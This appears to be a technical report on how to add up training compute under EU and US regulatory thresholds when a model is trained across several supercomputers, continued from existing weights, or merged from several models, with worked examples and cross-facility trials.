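The model passes the American threshold of 10^26 operations, although no site performed half that many. The executive order's cyber provision would not have covered it, because no machine was fast enough. Using a tenth of each machine, the three laboratories together would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 in 48 days, while the fastest of them alone would need 105 days.

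A cluster threshold is easier to apply, since an inspector needs only a list of chips and can check it before any training starts. Argonne's planned Solstice would exceed the 10^20 threshold by a factor of about 2.5, even if it ran only simulations. Inspectors can use a cluster threshold to identify sites where a large run could happen, but to identify a large model whose training was split across sites, they need to add up the compute used at each one.

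### Adding up the sites

The safest method is to apply the hardware formula to each site separately, with that site's own chips, hours, peak rate and utilisation, and then add the results. In this example, both sites train in BF16:

| | JUPITER | Frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Days | 60 | 30 |
| Peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 383 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 20% |
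| Operations | 9.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

The total across sites is 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, though each site's compute is below it. If the JUPITER run had used FP8, its column would use the FP8 peak rate.

The European Commission's shortcut for mixed hardware is to average the peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Here the average is 585 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying it by the combined chip-hours and an average utilisation of 25% gives 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22% too low and wrongly puts the total below the threshold.

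Most of the error comes from weighting by number of chips instead of chip-hours. Frontier supplied two-thirds of the chips but only half of the chip-hours, because its chips ran for half as long as the others. Weighting by chip-hours raises the average peak to 686 trillion operations per second and the total to 1.07 × 10^25 operations. The rest of the error comes from multiplying average peak by average utilisation, which ignores the fact that the faster chips also had higher utilisation.

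The Commission's formula assumes that all the chips run for the whole period. Calculating each period separately, as its guidelines suggest, removes the first error. Calculating by site removes both errors and matches the way centres keep their records.

Utilisation measured at one site is a poor guide to utilisation at another. In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how fast four US machines could fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model. On 64 nodes each, Aurora processed more than 2,100 samples per second and Polaris, an older machine at Argonne, about 250. Aurora's nodes have little more than twice the peak speed of Polaris's, so Aurora's utilisation must have been three or four times that of Polaris.

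Even chips of the same type differed in speed. Perlmutter has some A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory and others with 80. The 80-gigabyte chips ran the job more than four times as fast, because on the 40-gigabyte chips the job had to split the model's data across many chips and repeatedly fetch it.

Summing estimates from several sites can make the total slightly more certain. If the estimates for JUPITER and Frontier could each be wrong by 30%, for unrelated reasons, the likely error in their sum is about 25%. Summing does not reduce an error that affects both estimates in the same direction, such as a wrong parameter count.

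The architecture-based estimate avoids most of this work because its token count covers all the sites. If two sites process the same text, that text counts twice. The Commission applies the same principle to a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, counting about 10 trillion training tokens.

### How sites train one model together

Sites can average their updates at every training step, as groups of chips within one machine do, so that their copies of the model stay identical. This takes the same number of operations as training on one machine with the same total batch, because the calculation is the same.

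The network is the obstacle to splitting a training run across sites. A model with 70 billion parameters, like Apertus, takes up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Exchanging that much data at every step, at Apertus's full-scale pace of about six seconds per step, would require each site to send roughly 190 gigabits per second and receive as much.

The alternative is for each site to train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their copies. DiLoCo, a method from 2023 that later projects have built on, works as follows:

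1. Every site starts from the same shared model and trains its copy on its own data.
2. Each site reports how far its parameters have moved and how many tokens it processed.
3. A server averages these movements, giving more weight to sites that processed more tokens.
4. The server moves the shared model in the average direction, adds some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result back.

Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 1,000. Each merge takes only a few operations per parameter, which is negligible compared with the training.

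A model trained across several sites may need more operations to become equally good. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, keeping the number of tokens, the number of steps and the combined batch the same. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 28.2 with one site, 37.5 with two and 34.7 with three.

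With equal operations, the distributed models were worse than the single-site model, and matching it would have taken more training. The trial doesn't show how much more. It also doesn't show that three sites are better than two, because two of the three dropped out and the last one finished the run alone. The settings mattered a good deal too, since a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, improved the single-site result to 24.5.

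An earlier project, Photon, reported the opposite result, with distributed training ahead of centralised training on the same number of tokens. Palanciyan and colleagues object that Photon's distributed version took about eight times as many steps, so the comparison changed the training method as well as the arrangement of machines. The criticism is fair, but the number of operations depends on tokens and hardly at all on steps, so Photon is still some evidence that distributed training need not use more operations. The thresholds count every training operation, including any wasted by less efficient merging.

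Merging also lowers utilisation, because chips wait while the sites exchange parameters. In a test with two groups of chips on LUMI, exchanging parameters and saving checkpoints took about 110 seconds per round, regardless of the length of local training. That was 32% of the time with 100 local steps per round, 5.7% with 1,000 and 3.1% with 2,000. The delay grows with the size of the model, so each exchange would take about three hours for a model 100 times as large over an equally slow connection.

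Differences in speed between sites add to the waiting time. When the Dutch machine Snellius and LUMI had equal work, Snellius was idle for 75% of each round. Giving Snellius five times as much work per step cut its idle time to 8%. The two-site run took 19 hours 48 minutes, compared with 5 hours 41 minutes for the single-site run on the same number of tokens. A hardware-based estimate based on the utilisation of an ordinary run would therefore be far too high.

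### Trials between public supercomputers

Palanciyan and colleagues split a training run across Snellius, LUMI and Frontier, which are up to 7,400 kilometres apart. They argue that a single allocation from a science centre is too small to train a language model. This is not always true, since Apertus was trained on Alps alone, but it is true for many smaller groups.

Their run kept unusually good records. A coordinating server divided the text into blocks and lent them to the sites, which reported each block when they had trained on it. If a site crashed, its unfinished blocks went back into the pool. The sites completed 2,045 blocks, or about 4.3 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.5 × 10^19 operations:

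| Site | Chips | Blocks completed | Share | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 8 graphics dies | 1,181 | 58% | 8.9 × 10^18 |
| LUMI | 8 graphics dies | 649 | 32% | 4.9 × 10^18 |
| Snellius | 4 H100s | 215 | 11% | 1.6 × 10^18 |

Splitting the total in proportion to each site's peak speed would have given Snellius about 56% of the operations instead of 11%, because peak speed does not account for waiting or for differences in how long the sites trained. The server reclaimed only 25 blocks after crashes and departures, 1.2% of those it had assigned, and other jobs could train on them later. Any work already done on a reclaimed block is counted in the chip-hours but not in the token count.

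In a larger trial, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on chemistry problems, using 1,788 GPUs (counting each die or tile as one) on Aurora, Frontier, Perlmutter and Polaris. Each machine trained on a different kind of problem, such as predicting reactions or converting chemical names. The merged model did better across the whole set of problems than any site's own copy. The four machines trained for eight rounds of about 40 minutes each. Even at peak speed throughout, they would have performed about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a tenth of the lower EU threshold.

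The laboratories in that trial had reserved 64 nodes on each machine for the same hours. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without reservations, queueing can take up most of a run's total time and that the delays vary unpredictably between centres.

Kotevska and colleagues also describe a project that has gone beyond trials. Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, further trained Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters on scientific papers published after Meta had collected its data. They split the papers evenly among the sites. The laboratories have since moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models there on proprietary data, but they have not published operation counts for those models.

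Outside government laboratories, Palanciyan and colleagues describe the same approach in OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1, two 2024 projects that trained models across distant sites at increasing scale. The published trials between scientific supercomputers are still far smaller than the Apertus training run. They show that sites with different chips can train one model, but they are weak evidence about how efficiently a run near 10^25 FLOP would work.

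### Continuing from an existing model

When developers start from existing weights, the Commission tells them to count the compute used to produce those weights toward the 10^25 threshold. A laboratory that continues training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus starts at about 6.7 × 10^24 operations. Training on another 5 trillion tokens would bring the total to 8.8 × 10^24, while training on 8 trillion instead would bring it to 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

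Training on those 8 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 million node-hours on Aurora at 25% utilisation, within the usual range of an INCITE award. An ordinary award could therefore take an open model past the EU threshold while supplying only a third of the operations. A centre that uses node-hours to rule out small projects first has to check whether each project is training a new model or continuing to train an existing one.

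Under the Commission's guidelines, a laboratory that modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version, with the legal duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus, a third is 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or training on a little over 5 trillion tokens.

The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more operations in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The new provider's documentation must cover only the modification, including its training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to pose it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

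Because the limit is relative to the original model's training compute, a laboratory could add 1.2 × 10^25 operations to the largest Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25, without normally becoming a provider. That addition alone exceeds the EU threshold. If the laboratory did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of the relevant EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For Llama 3.1, the limit is almost four times higher when the original total is known.

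The rules also leave a gap for models just below the threshold. Suppose a laboratory adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 8 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the addition is 31% of the original compute, which is under the one-third limit. The laboratory would therefore not normally become a provider, and the original developer's version is still below 10^25. The one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could treat such a case differently. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the limit for now.

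### Merged models and mixtures of experts

Developers can also merge several finished models by averaging their parameters to make one model of the same size. The Commission counts the training behind all the weights that go into the merged model. Erben and colleagues agree in substance, but specify that any shared starting model should be counted once and the training unique to each version added to it. Counting the shared part again for every version would include operations that no computer performed.

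The same logic applies to sites that periodically merge their models. After each merge, every site starts from the shared model and does its own separate training in the next round. Adding up the rounds gives the sum of the compute used at all sites.

If developers build a mixture of experts from existing models, each of which becomes an expert, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the model with the most training compute. Ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train would count as 10^25 instead of 10^26. The Commission's instruction, however, covers all existing weights that developers integrate into a model, so it appears to require the sum.

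Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations, makes eight copies, and trains each copy on a different subject with another 6 × 10^23:

| What the laboratory does with the eight copies | Commission's rule | Erben and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averages them into one model | 1.08 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Joins them into a mixture of experts | 1.08 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 |

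The Commission's figures assume that it would count the base model once. Any training after the copies are joined comes on top.

Erben and colleagues compare the mixture to an ensemble, in which separate models each answer a question and software picks the best answer. They do not add up the compute of the models in an ensemble, because combining them this way draws on existing abilities and changes no parameters. The comparison is weak because a mixture of experts is a single model, which developers usually go on training as a whole. It is also hard to see why the compute for eight copies should count in full when a laboratory averages them but not when it keeps all their parameters. In their annex, however, Erben and colleagues do add up the compute of the components when developers combine separately trained models for text and images.

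The paper recommends the largest-model rule because it is practical, but accepts that the rule could leave operations uncounted if someone combined one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Adding up the operations for all components is better for a threshold on cumulative compute, and a laboratory that knows the total for the largest component can usually find the totals for the others.

### Who holds the records

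In a distributed run, each centre has job logs only for its own machine, and these can split its contribution across many jobs. Frontier limits jobs to 24 hours, so a 30-day contribution would appear as at least 30 separate jobs. LUMI's standard limit is 48 hours, and Snellius allows 120.

The server that merges the models usually holds the fullest record, though it may do no training itself. Li and colleagues ran theirs on an Argonne cluster without GPUs, and Palanciyan and colleagues used a virtual machine. DiLoCo's weighted average requires a token count from every site, so the server receives the counts needed for an architecture-based compute total. The sites report these counts themselves, but an inspector can check them against the chip-hours in each centre's logs, which a false entry on the server would not change.

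When a consortium releases a general-purpose model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider. The provider must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins and keep track of it afterwards. Once it is clear that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

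The coordinator can make that estimate without knowing how much each site will contribute. Palanciyan and colleagues projected how their scheduling software would divide a run of 100 billion tokens between LUMI and Snellius. LUMI's share was 30% with short queues at both centres, 61% when Snellius was busy, and 0% when LUMI was busy. The total was about 3.6 × 10^20 operations in every case.

When a model is trained in successive stages, the missing records belong to whoever trained the earlier model. Erben and colleagues want providers to keep the cluster specifications, duration, measured utilisation and estimation method for each training phase. A centre that releases a model could publish the operation count for each stage with the weights, so that the next laboratory can add its own count to the total.
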